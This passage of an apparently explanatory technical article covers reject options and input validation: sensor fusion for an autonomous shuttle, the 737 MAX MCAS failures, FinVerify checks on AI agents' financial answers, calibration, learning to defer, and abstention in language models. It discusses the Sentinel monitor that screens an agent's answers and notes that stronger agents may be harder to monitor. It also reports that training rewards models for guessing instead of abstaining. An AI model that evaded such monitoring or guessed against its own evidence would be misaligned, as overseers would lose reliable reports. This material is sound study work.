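| Share of readings that arrive | Average error variance, as a multiple of q |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | at least 1.2 |
| 50 percent | at least 3.6 |
| 35 percent | at least 16 |
| 31 percent | at least 156 |

The filter must also account for which readings arrived. Sinopoli and colleagues compare their filter with one that gives every reading the same fixed weight. In the example with a = 1.25, their formula implies that a filter using the weight suited to no lost readings needs about 45 percent of readings to arrive, rather than 36 percent.

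The assumption of independent losses is the weakest part of the result, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose 90 percent of readings arrive overall, but after one loss the chance of another is 75 percent. With a = 1.2, each further loss multiplies the variance by 1.44 and has a probability of 0.75. Since 0.75 × 1.44 is 1.08, which is more than 1, the expected error is unbounded despite the high arrival rate. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses losses that cluster in this way. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) calculates the threshold for a wide class of systems with several unknown quantities, for which the original work generally gave only upper and lower limits.

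For safety, the average error is often the wrong measure. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, study the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen limit, which is closer to what a designer needs to know. For example, errors in the shuttle's gap don't multiply from step to step, so a is 1 and the threshold is zero. The expected error stays bounded as long as some readings arrive, however few, but the shuttle could hit a wall while waiting for the next one.

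### Three sensors that disagree

Now suppose that all the readings arrive and pass their separate checks, but don't match. The shuttle's sensors report these gaps to the same obstacle, where σ is the standard deviation of each sensor's error:

- radar: 42.0 m (σ = 0.5 m);
- lidar: 39.0 m (σ = 0.3 m);
- camera: 39.5 m (σ = 1.0 m).

Some difference between readings is normal, so the validator checks whether each difference is larger than noise would explain. If the errors in two readings are independent and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the difference is √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

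| Pair | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar | 3.0 m | 0.58 m | 5.1 |
| Radar and camera | 2.5 m | 1.12 m | 2.2 |
| Lidar and camera | 0.5 m | 1.04 m | 0.5 |

If the radar and lidar were both working and their errors followed a bell curve, a difference of 5.1 standard deviations would occur about once in 3.7 million comparisons, or about once in 50 hours of driving at 20 comparisons a second. The two readings can therefore be treated as contradictory, but the test can't identify which sensor is wrong.

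Both sensors may be working. The radar might be picking up a wall behind the obstacle, or its reading might be old. At 15 m/s the gap shrinks by 3 m in 200 ms, so a radar reading 200 ms older than the lidar's would produce exactly this conflict. The validator should therefore adjust all readings to the same moment before comparing them.

The camera reading is some evidence for the lidar over the radar. It agrees closely with the lidar and is 2.2 standard deviations from the radar. With a limit of two standard deviations, the radar conflicts with both other sensors, while the lidar conflicts only with the radar. Suppose that either the radar or the lidar is faulty, that both are equally likely to be, and that a faulty sensor is equally likely to report any distance. The readings then favour the lidar by about 12 to 1. This is useful evidence but far from proof, because the odds would be even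 if heavy rain made the lidar 12 times as likely to fail as the radar.

### Votes, intervals and the smaller gap

Intervals give a less decisive answer. Taking three standard deviations on each side, the radar places the gap between 40.5 and 43.5 m, the lidar between 38.1 and 39.9 m, and the camera between 36.5 and 42.5 m. Keith Marzullo's algorithm from the 1980s finds where such intervals overlap. It sorts all the endpoints and goes through them from the lowest, adding one to a count when an interval begins and subtracting one when it ends.

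| Endpoint | Event | Intervals covering the next stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 m | Camera begins | 1 |
| 38.1 m | Lidar begins | 2 |
| 39.9 m | Lidar ends | 1 |
| 40.5 m | Radar begins | 2 |
| 42.5 m | Camera ends | 1 |
| 43.5 m | Radar ends | 0 |

No distance falls within all three intervals. The camera's interval is wide enough to overlap both the lidar's and the radar's, so two separate stretches each fall within two intervals, and the result is a tie. The earlier comparison favoured the lidar because it used the distances between the readings, whereas an interval gives a reading near its edge the same weight as one in the middle.

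A program that needs a single stretch may return the first one it finds, which would settle the tie arbitrarily. In a safer form of Marzullo's algorithm, the designer specifies how many intervals may be wrong. If that number is one, the algorithm returns everything from the lowest to the highest point that two intervals share, here 38.1 to 42.5 m. The true gap must lie in that range as long as no more than one interval is wrong.

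Other rules give other answers:

| Rule | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all three | 39.8 m, with a calculated σ of 0.25 m | Mixes in the wrong reading and hides the conflict |
| Middle reading | 39.5 m | Fails if two sensors err in the same direction |
| Majority within 1 m of each other | 39.0 to 39.5 m | Depends on the tolerance |
| Marzullo, allowing one fault | 38.1 to 42.5 m | May be too wide to be useful |
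| Smallest reading | 39.0 m | One faulty sensor can stop the shuttle |

The weighted average is the worst of these because its calculated uncertainty is smaller than that of any single sensor, even though two of the three sensors contradict each other. The majority rule only works for a narrow range of tolerances. With a tolerance of 2.5 m instead of 1 m, the camera agrees with both of the other sensors, and the vote is tied again.

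Acting on the smallest gap is a sensible rule for braking because an early stop usually does less harm than a late one. But random noise alone pulls the smallest of several readings below the true value, and a faulty lidar reading of 2 m would bring the shuttle to an emergency stop with traffic behind it. Voting would prevent that stop, but it would also discard the only correct reading if the lidar detected a cyclist whom the radar and camera missed.

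The shuttle should therefore take a report from any one working sensor seriously when deciding whether there is an obstacle at all. When measuring the distance to an obstacle that all three have found, it can use the middle reading or Marzullo's range, and brake for the lower end if in doubt. Here it has time to take more readings. Even at 39.0 m, the shuttle can travel another 20.25 m before it must brake at its full 6 m/s², ignoring any brake delay. That takes 1.35 seconds, enough for 27 more sets of readings, and the shuttle can slow down gently in the meantime.

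### Faults that sensors share

Voting works well when sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in a million. But if 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, the chance of that shared failure is 50 in a million, about 17 times as high.

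Shared causes of error are easy to overlook. The lidar and camera may look through the same dirty window, all three sensors may use the same power supply or clock, and one error in measuring their positions on the vehicle may shift all three gaps. A fourth sensor would help little behind the same window, but more if it worked on a different principle and were mounted elsewhere.

The number of sensors also limits how many corrupted ones any method can tolerate. Suppose that up to f sensors may report anything at all. With only 2f sensors, half could report a gap of 39 m and the other half 42 m. Either half could be the corrupted one, and no calculation can tell which, so correcting f faults takes at least 2f + 1 sensors. Detecting that something is wrong takes only f + 1. Two sensors can therefore reveal one fault, and three can correct it.

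These counts hold only if every sensor measures the same quantity. If only one of the shuttle's ten sensors measures brake pressure, the other nine may be unable to correct its errors. More generally, the sensors that remain after removing any 2f must still be enough to determine the state of the system. Even then, a corrupted sensor can introduce errors small enough to pass as noise. For example, a check that allows the lidar and the camera to differ by three standard deviations would let a corrupted camera shift its reading by about 3 m.

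### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019. The 737 MAX has a function called MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too high (FAA, 2020). The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

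Wrong data from one sensor activated MCAS. When the pilots raised the nose with the electric switches and then released them, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the tail surface further by a fixed amount, until the pilots could no longer counter it with the control column alone. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated. Indonesia's investigators listed reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

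On the Boeing 737 MAX, a separate unit tested each angle-of-attack sensor's electrical circuit and labelled the data "valid" if the circuit worked. That check could detect a broken wire, but not a bent vane or a bad calibration. The FAA calls wrong data that passes the check "valid erroneous" data, and both accidents involved it. A bird strike that breaks off the vane also produces it, because a counterweight inside the sensor then falls and makes the reading too high, which can activate MCAS.

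If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the new software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Boeing chose that limit to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. When the sensors agree within the limit, the software takes the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. For example, if the left sensor and the previous result are both at 3 degrees while the right sensor swings between 0 and 6, the median stays at 3. This method can dampen a swinging signal, but it can't show which of two steady readings is right because the previous result is not a third measurement.

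Pilots' groups and bereaved families objected that two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, and asked for a third. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that made the changes compulsory, that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. The software doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor if it can switch MCAS off. This argument is sound for MCAS but would not apply to the shuttle, which cannot switch off its brakes when two sensors disagree.

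Three weaknesses remain in the comparison:

- If the circuit test detects that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps working with the other, and there is nothing to compare it with.
- If both sensors fail in the same way at the same time, they still agree.
- A steady error of less than 5.5 degrees passes.

The FAA considers the first two extremely unlikely or nearly so, and tested the third. It also relies on limits to MCAS that still work when the sensor comparison misses a fault. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the aircraft level with the control column.

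A comparison can fail by giving no warning or by giving a false one. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show a warning when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software mistakenly enabled it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The other aircraft had both readings but no such warning. A false warning occurred while Boeing was testing a new monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers. A warning light came on because the computers were working from slightly different inputs. In the approved design, the standby computer uses the same data as the active one for this comparison. This reduces false alarms, but the comparison can then detect faults in the computing and not in the input.

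### Documents that disagree

Conflicts between documents are harder to measure because the figures in them rarely come with a standard deviation. Many of these conflicts are only apparent. Two reports may both be correct but give different revenues because they cover different years. Before flagging two figures as contradictory, a validator has to confirm that they describe the same thing, for the same period, in the same unit.

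In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to financial answers written by AI agents. They first had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from an existing dataset. It attributed 76 percent to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two answers to arithmetic or accounting errors, so repeating the agents' calculations would have caught very few of the wrong answers. In one case, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

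FinVerify runs up to five kinds of check on an answer. They cover whether the information was public by the relevant date, whether the source supports the numbers, whether the numbers are comparable, whether the calculation is right, and whether the agent used the right financial definition. A language model extracts the figures and supporting quotations, and ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence. Fixed rules then decide:

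- reject the answer if any required check proves a violation;
- abstain if there is no proven violation but a required check could not finish;
- accept only if every required check passes.

These correspond to fail, undetermined and pass. For instance, FinVerify treats a document published after the cut-off date as a violation, but abstains if the document's date is unknown. It also abstains if no check applies, so that an input can't pass without being checked. If a check relies on a learned model's judgement instead of an authoritative record, failing that check can lead only to an abstention.

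In one example of a proven violation, FinVerify rejected an agent's answer that Texas Instruments had total current assets of $8,946 million. The agent had added correctly, and every figure it used came from the company's filing. But the company's own formula for the total has five parts, and the agent had left out one of them, $4,804 million of inventory. The correct total was $13,750 million.

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the evidence and accepts or rejects the answer. Each cell gives FinVerify's count first and the judge's second.

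| Test set | Answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 |
| FinQA | 600 | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could check answers against figures and formulas that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. Only one of the 485 answers it accepted there was wrong. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage and a table to work from, and it accepted more wrong answers than the judge did. But the judge's stricter screening was of little use, because it also rejected more than half of the correct answers.

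The results on Agent Finance Reasoning are harder to reconcile with a rule that rejects only proven violations. FinVerify rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers, or 39 percent. A language model chose the facts used in the proofs, and if it assigns a figure to the wrong year, the code can "prove" a violation that doesn't exist. On this test FinVerify also counted a missing part of an answer as a violation, so a mistake about what the question required could also cause a false rejection. Guan and colleagues did not analyse the false rejections, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

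The comparison with the judge is also uneven because FinVerify could read company filings that the judge could not. Some of its advantage on three of the test sets may therefore come from better evidence rather than better rules. The five kinds of check came from the same 190 wrong answers that appear in Agent Finance Reasoning, which may inflate the result on that set. Guan and colleagues present FinVerify as an aid to human reviewers, who would receive the 67 abstentions on that set.

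## Rejecting inputs the model is likely to get wrong

A model can get an input wrong even if the input passes every check described so far. Suppose the shuttle's camera detects an object on the road, and a model has to label it "bag", which the shuttle can drive over, or "solid", which it must stop for. The image is sharp, recent and authentic, but the pale, rounded shape in it could be a plastic bag or a rock. A model without a reject option will pick one label anyway.

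### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for withholding a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when an input falls in a region where the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too different from the examples in the training data.

More training data doesn't always resolve ambiguity. If bags and rocks look the same at the camera's resolution, another million images won't help the model tell them apart. The model may also be too simple for the pattern, for example if it separates two classes with a straight line when the true boundary is curved. Novel inputs occur because no training set covers every situation, a cracked lens produces images unlike those used in training, and new kinds of object appear on the road after training ends.

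A separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the model, is mainly suited to detecting novel inputs, while a dependent rejector uses the model's confidence and can detect ambiguous ones. Engineers can also combine the two and refuse an input if either rejects it. Engineers train an integrated rejector, the third design, together with the model, so the model can specialise in the inputs it will accept. But this requires a purpose-built training method, and changing how often the model rejects inputs may require retraining.

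### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how well a reject option works. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, write them as

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] ÷ coverage,

where E means the average over all inputs, and g(x) is 1 if the model predicts on input x and 0 if it abstains. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct prediction as 0, selective risk is the error rate among the predictions given.

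Suppose the shuttle's model labels 1,000 images and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8 percent. A rejector withholds 200 predictions, including 64 of the 80 errors. Coverage is 80 percent, and selective risk is 16 ÷ 800, or 2 percent. Withholding 200 predictions at random would remove only about 16 errors and leave the error rate at 8 percent.

Each figure is meaningless without the other. A model that answers one easy case in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero.

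### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the confidence at which a model should stop predicting. Let Cc be the cost of a correct prediction, Ce the cost of an error and Cr the cost of a rejection. If the model's prediction has probability p of being right, the expected cost of using it is

p × Cc + (1 − p) × Ce.

The system should use the prediction if this is no more than Cr. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (Ce − Cr) ÷ (Ce − Cc).

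For the shuttle, suppose a correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 100, and a rejection has a loss of 5 because the shuttle slows down to take more images. The threshold is then (100 − 5) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.95.

| Probability of being right | Expected cost of predicting | Cost of rejecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 5 | Predict |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 | Reject |

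A model should reject an input only if rejecting has a lower expected loss than predicting. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 100 and a correct one has a loss of 0. With two labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so predicting it has an expected loss of at most 50. If rejecting had a loss of 60, the model should always predict.

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for driving into a rock, 20 for stopping for a bag, and 5 for rejecting the input. The system should then accept the label "bag" only if its probability is at least (1,000 − 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.995, but it can accept "solid" at (20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.75. A single threshold would be too lax for "bag" or too strict for "solid".

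### When the confidence score is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability that a prediction is right, but a model supplies only an estimate. A model is calibrated if its estimates match how often it is right, so that predictions scored 0.96 are right 96 percent of the time. If the shuttle's predictions scored 0.96 are right only 90 percent of the time, the shuttle still predicts under the rule because the score is above 0.95. The average loss from predicting is then 10, compared with 5 from rejecting.

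Real models can be much further off. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates whether an agent's answers about hospital records are correct. The monitor gave 44 percent of one agent's answers raw scores between 0.9 and 1.0, but only 71 percent of those were right. At the shuttle's costs, acting on them would cost an average of 29 each, nearly six times the cost of rejecting them.

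Engineers can correct the scores using cases with known answers that they kept out of training. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the success rate of cases with similar scores, while keeping the scores in order. In Song and colleagues' tests, it helped cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on new questions from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Engineers can instead choose the threshold by measuring the error rates at each possible value, which Hendrickx and colleagues prefer when the scores are only estimates.

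### Ranking errors last

A model can rank its predictions well even if its confidence scores are inaccurate. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) studied models that label cells from cervical screening as normal or abnormal and could refer uncertain cases to a specialist. It used 917 images to compare the better of two models with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from both.

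| Measure | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6 percent | 97.3 percent |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. But when Albzour and Lam sorted the predictions from most to least confident, the ensemble's first error came much later. Averaging pulls confidence towards the middle of the range, which made calibration worse. It also lowers confidence when only one model is confidently wrong, so errors rank lower.

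Coverage before the first error is a fragile measure because it depends on a single image. The single model made one confident mistake after about 168 predictions, and a different set of images might have put that mistake much earlier or later. The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells, which is the worse error in screening. All of its errors were among the 27 percent of predictions with the lowest confidence, so referring those cases would have caught them, but nobody could have chosen that cut-off without already knowing where the errors were.

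### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold because it produced few errors on test data is risky, since some of that success may be luck. Jürgens and colleagues use a method called selection with guaranteed risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 1 percent, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 0.1 percent.
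2. Collect calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
3. For each possible threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. Divide the acceptable chance of failure among the thresholds, because trying many of them gives luck more opportunities.
5. Of the thresholds whose upper limit is within the acceptable risk, use the one with the highest coverage.

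The guarantee takes a lot of data. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.1 percent at n = 688. If the engineers try 10 thresholds and divide the 0.1 percent chance of failure equally among them, they need 917 accepted cases without an error. When no threshold meets the target, the system has to reject everything or its owners have to accept more risk.

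The guarantee also assumes that the cases in use resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Suppose the shuttle's accepted predictions are wrong 0.5 percent of the time by day and 5.5 percent at night. If 10 percent of the calibration images come from night driving, the average error rate is

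0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 percent.

In winter, half of the driving may be at night, which would raise the average to 3 percent with the same model and threshold. Even in summer, the 1 percent is only an average, so passengers at night face a much higher risk.

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict which forecasts would have large errors. This model uses only the recent history of a series, so it can reject a case before the forecasting model runs. On later data from the same collections of monthly and quarterly figures, the correlation between predicted and actual error rankings was between 0.71 and 0.90. The rankings were less accurate on a different collection, where a simple measure of how much recent errors had varied sometimes did better. Retraining with 30 percent of the new collection's forecasts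 restored much of the lost accuracy. The shuttle's operator should likewise collect local calibration data before running the shuttle in a new town.

### Confidence far from the training data

A model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers learn only where the boundary between two classes lies, and their confidence rises with distance from it. Suppose a simple classifier calculates the probability of "solid" as

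1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d measures how far an image lies on the "solid" side of the boundary. If d was between −2 and 2 for all the training images, the classifier's highest confidence on familiar images is 88 percent. A strange image with a d of 10 gets 99.995 percent. A threshold of 0.95 would accept the strange image and reject every familiar one.

Novelty detectors measure where an input lies relative to the training data. A distance score might be the average distance from the input to its 100 nearest training examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input is from the centre of the training data, adjusting for the data being more spread out in some directions than others. A density score estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data. For images, engineers usually calculate these scores from a network's internal representation, the list of numbers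 it computes just before its output.

Each of these scores also needs a threshold. If the shuttle rejects images that are further away than 99 percent of ordinary ones, it will reject 1 percent of ordinary images. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that some detectors never give a new input a higher score than the most unusual training example. With such a detector, every threshold rejects either nothing or some of the training data.

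Jürgens and colleagues compared distance scores with other ways of predicting errors in identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. For each of 17,556 test spectra, a group of five neural networks ranked up to 256 candidate molecules, and the top-ranked candidate was right only 13 percent of the time. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale derived from the area under the risk-coverage curve, where 0 is perfect rejection and 1 is no better than random.

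| Score used for rejection | Result |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty about which candidate is right | 0.347 |
| Confidence in the first choice | 0.366 |
| Disagreement among the five networks | 0.438 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 |
| Uncertainty about the molecule's features | 0.917 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.985 |

Both distance scores were almost useless here, and counting the candidates worked far better. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the networks' internal representation may not be organised by how hard a spectrum is to identify. The benchmark also keeps the test molecules structurally different from the training molecules, so nearly every test case was new to some degree, and the distance scores may have had little to distinguish.

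This was one chemistry task, and it tested whether the scores predict errors, not whether they detect a broken instrument. A distance score could still help detect a cracked lens on the shuttle. But it shouldn't replace a check on the model's confidence, and engineers should test it on the faults they expect it to catch.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much data a model had, while epistemic uncertainty exists only because the training data is limited. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a model that abstains only because of epistemic uncertainty.

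They measure it by expected regret, which is how much worse the model's prediction is likely to be than that of an ideal predictor with full knowledge of how the data arise. The model's total expected loss is the sum of two parts:

total expected loss = unavoidable loss + expected regret.

An ordinary rejector compares the total expected loss with the cost of rejecting, while Franc and Paplham's compares only the regret part of that loss. They prove that their rule gives the lowest average cost when only regret and rejections count. The proof assumes that the model describes the data correctly except for some unknown parameters.

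In one example, a model predicts a number from an input x after seeing 10 training examples, most of them with x near 0. The noise in the answer has a variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². At x = 0 that is 2.66, so an ordinary rejector with a limit of 2 would always abstain there, even after a million examples. Expected regret at x = 0 is only about 0.3, because 10 examples are enough to estimate the average fairly well. This is below the epistemic rejector's limit of 1, so it predicts. At x = −8 there is almost no noise, but there are no training examples nearby, so expected regret is large and the epistemic rejector abstains.

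This rule would be dangerous on its own in the shuttle. Suppose people standing at a certain kerb step into the road half the time, and nothing in the image shows who will. A model that has learned this perfectly has no regret, because the ideal predictor would also be wrong half the time. The epistemic rejector would therefore accept the prediction "will not cross". For braking, the total expected loss is the better measure. Jürgens and colleagues' results support this, since total uncertainty predicted errors better than disagreement among the networks, which mainly reflects limited training. Expected regret is more useful for deciding which new training data to collect.

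### Who decides after a rejection

Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for rejection, but the real cost depends on who or what decides next. Learning to defer takes this into account by comparing the model with a particular expert, which may be a person or a larger model. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the optimal rule for a model that is already trained: defer if

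model's expected loss − expert's expected loss ≥ c,

where c is the cost of consulting the expert.

Suppose an error costs 100 and consulting a remote operator costs 2. The table compares this rule with Chow's rule at a fixed rejection cost of 5.

| Image | Model's error rate | Operator's error rate | Cost of predicting | Cost of deferring | Learning to defer | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
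| Dense fog | 20 percent | 19 percent | 20 | 21 | Predict | Reject |
| Unusual vehicle | 6 percent | 1 percent | 6 | 3 | Defer | Reject |
| Faded road sign | 4 percent | 0.5 percent | 4 | 2.5 | Defer | Predict |

Fog obscures the operator's view almost as much as the model's input, so consulting the operator is not worthwhile. Relying on the model is also a poor choice, so a shuttle that can slow down should have that option too. For the road sign, the model is confident enough that Chow's rule would accept its prediction, but the operator would still do better.

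An expert's error rate on a new input is hard to estimate before asking. Soen and colleagues note that rules based only on the model's confidence can fail when experts are specialised, because the model's low confidence doesn't show whether a particular expert can help. Their own method learns from past cases where the model or the expert did well. They report that it was competitive with existing methods and more robust when they corrupted the data. An expert's error rate can also rise with the number of cases referred, since people make more mistakes when overloaded.

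### An agent that can withhold its answer

Song and colleagues tested Chow's rule on agents that answer questions about intensive-care records by writing database queries. Their monitor, Sentinel, leaves the agent unchanged and reads its reasoning, its queries and the results. It can refuse a question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway through, or withhold the finished answer.

The scoring gives one point for a correct answer or for refusing a question that the database can't answer. Refusing an answerable question scores zero, and each mistake loses λ points. For an answerable question, this is Chow's rule with Cc = −1, Cr = 0 and Ce = λ, so the threshold is λ ÷ (1 + λ). Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the results of Sentinel applying these thresholds to the finished answers of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

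| Penalty for a mistake | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 84 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38 percent | 73 percent |
| 4 | 0.8 | 17 percent | 86 percent |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3 percent | 95 percent |

With the larger GPT-4o and a penalty of 1, Sentinel raised accuracy from 54 to 69 percent and reduced coverage from 84 to 55 percent. The average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. Stopping hopeless attempts early also saved 13 percent of the agent's steps without lowering the score.

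With a penalty of 9, the score rose from −3.02 to 0.03, but a system that refused every question would also have scored 0.03. Only three of the 2,101 test questions produced an answer with an estimated probability above 0.9. Sentinel avoided the losses by withholding almost every answer, so the agent was not accurate enough for work with such high stakes.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because a language model judged many of the answers. In a sample of answers that did not exactly match the expected result, the judge disagreed with human raters 26 percent of the time, though its errors roughly cancelled out. The test also covered only one database. Sentinel worked best on weak agents whose failures left obvious signs, such as error messages. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes, and Song and colleagues expect that better agents may be harder to monitor.

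### Questions that have no answer

Sentinel uses one classifier to judge whether a question is answerable and another to judge whether the answer is right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) provides evidence for separating the two. In tests on five fairly small language models, confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it barely distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. A system therefore can't use a single confidence threshold to tell whether the question is unanswerable or the model has just answered it wrong.

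*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates questions that are inherently unanswerable from those that a particular model can't answer. This distinction matters when choosing who or what should handle a rejected question. A stronger model may help with the second kind, but passing a question with a false premise to another model only creates another risk of a made-up answer.

Language models have often done badly at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs that reasoning models had internally represented a problem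 as unsolvable even though they still output an answer. If so, the failure is partly in how models use the information they have.

More recent models do better on at least one older test. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) used 10,000 questions about short passages, roughly half of which could not be answered from the passage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 8.5 to 11.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, while three open models without extra training answered 28.9 to 51.1 percent.

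Even the lower figures may be too high, because some of the "unanswerable" questions may have answers. Sekharan and colleagues had another language model check the disputed answers, and it rated more than 90 percent of them as supported by the passage. If those ratings are correct, the two leading models wrongly answered only about 1 percent of the questions. But the checking model may share their tendency to find an answer where there is none, so people would need to check a sample of the ratings.

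Questions about invented subjects avoid some of this doubt because they have no correct answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses such questions and reports that a model's behaviour on them is a good predictor of its behaviour on rare but real subjects. The questions are therefore a practical test for systems that will encounter unusual cases.

### Training a model to abstain

Models guess partly because training often rewards guessing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If only correct answers are rewarded, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of success earns more reward on average than abstaining.

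*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for abstaining or taking another safe fallback. The reward is 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error. An attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p, so the model should attempt the task only if p is at least c. This reward scheme builds Chow's rule into the training of an integrated rejector.

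In practice, simply adding the reward worked badly. In a maze task, a fallback reward of 0.4 soon led the model to take the fallback every time, while a reward of 0.1 led it almost never to do so. Once a model nearly always falls back, it makes too few attempts for training to reinforce the successful ones. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

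The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task.

On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of all problems, including those the model declined to answer. The success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points (from 20.9 to 17.8 percent, if the original model always gave an answer). On that assumption, the cautious model answered about 27 percent of the problems and got a third of those answers wrong, although a reward of 0.8 should make it answer only when it has at least an 80 percent chance of being right. Part of that gap may arise because GracefulRL encourages some attempts at hard problems. A system that used this model would still need to measure the model's selective risk and might need a second check before acting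 on its answers.

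## Choosing a safe response to rejection

A shuttle travelling at 15 m/s keeps moving even if its model rejects an input and returns no output. Holding its speed is then as much an action as braking, and either may be wrong. The designers therefore have to choose a fallback in advance and work out when it is safe.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into three parts:

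- the fallback, which can keep the system safe from its present state;
- the monitor, which checks whether a proposed action would preserve safety;
- the intervention rule, which determines what replaces an action that fails the check.

The fallback must itself pass the monitor. Suppose the shuttle's fallback is to pull over to the kerb, and a cyclist is riding alongside. The monitor would reject that manoeuvre if the driving software proposed it, and it is just as unsafe as a fallback. The monitor would then have rejected both the software's original proposal and the fallback while the shuttle kept moving.

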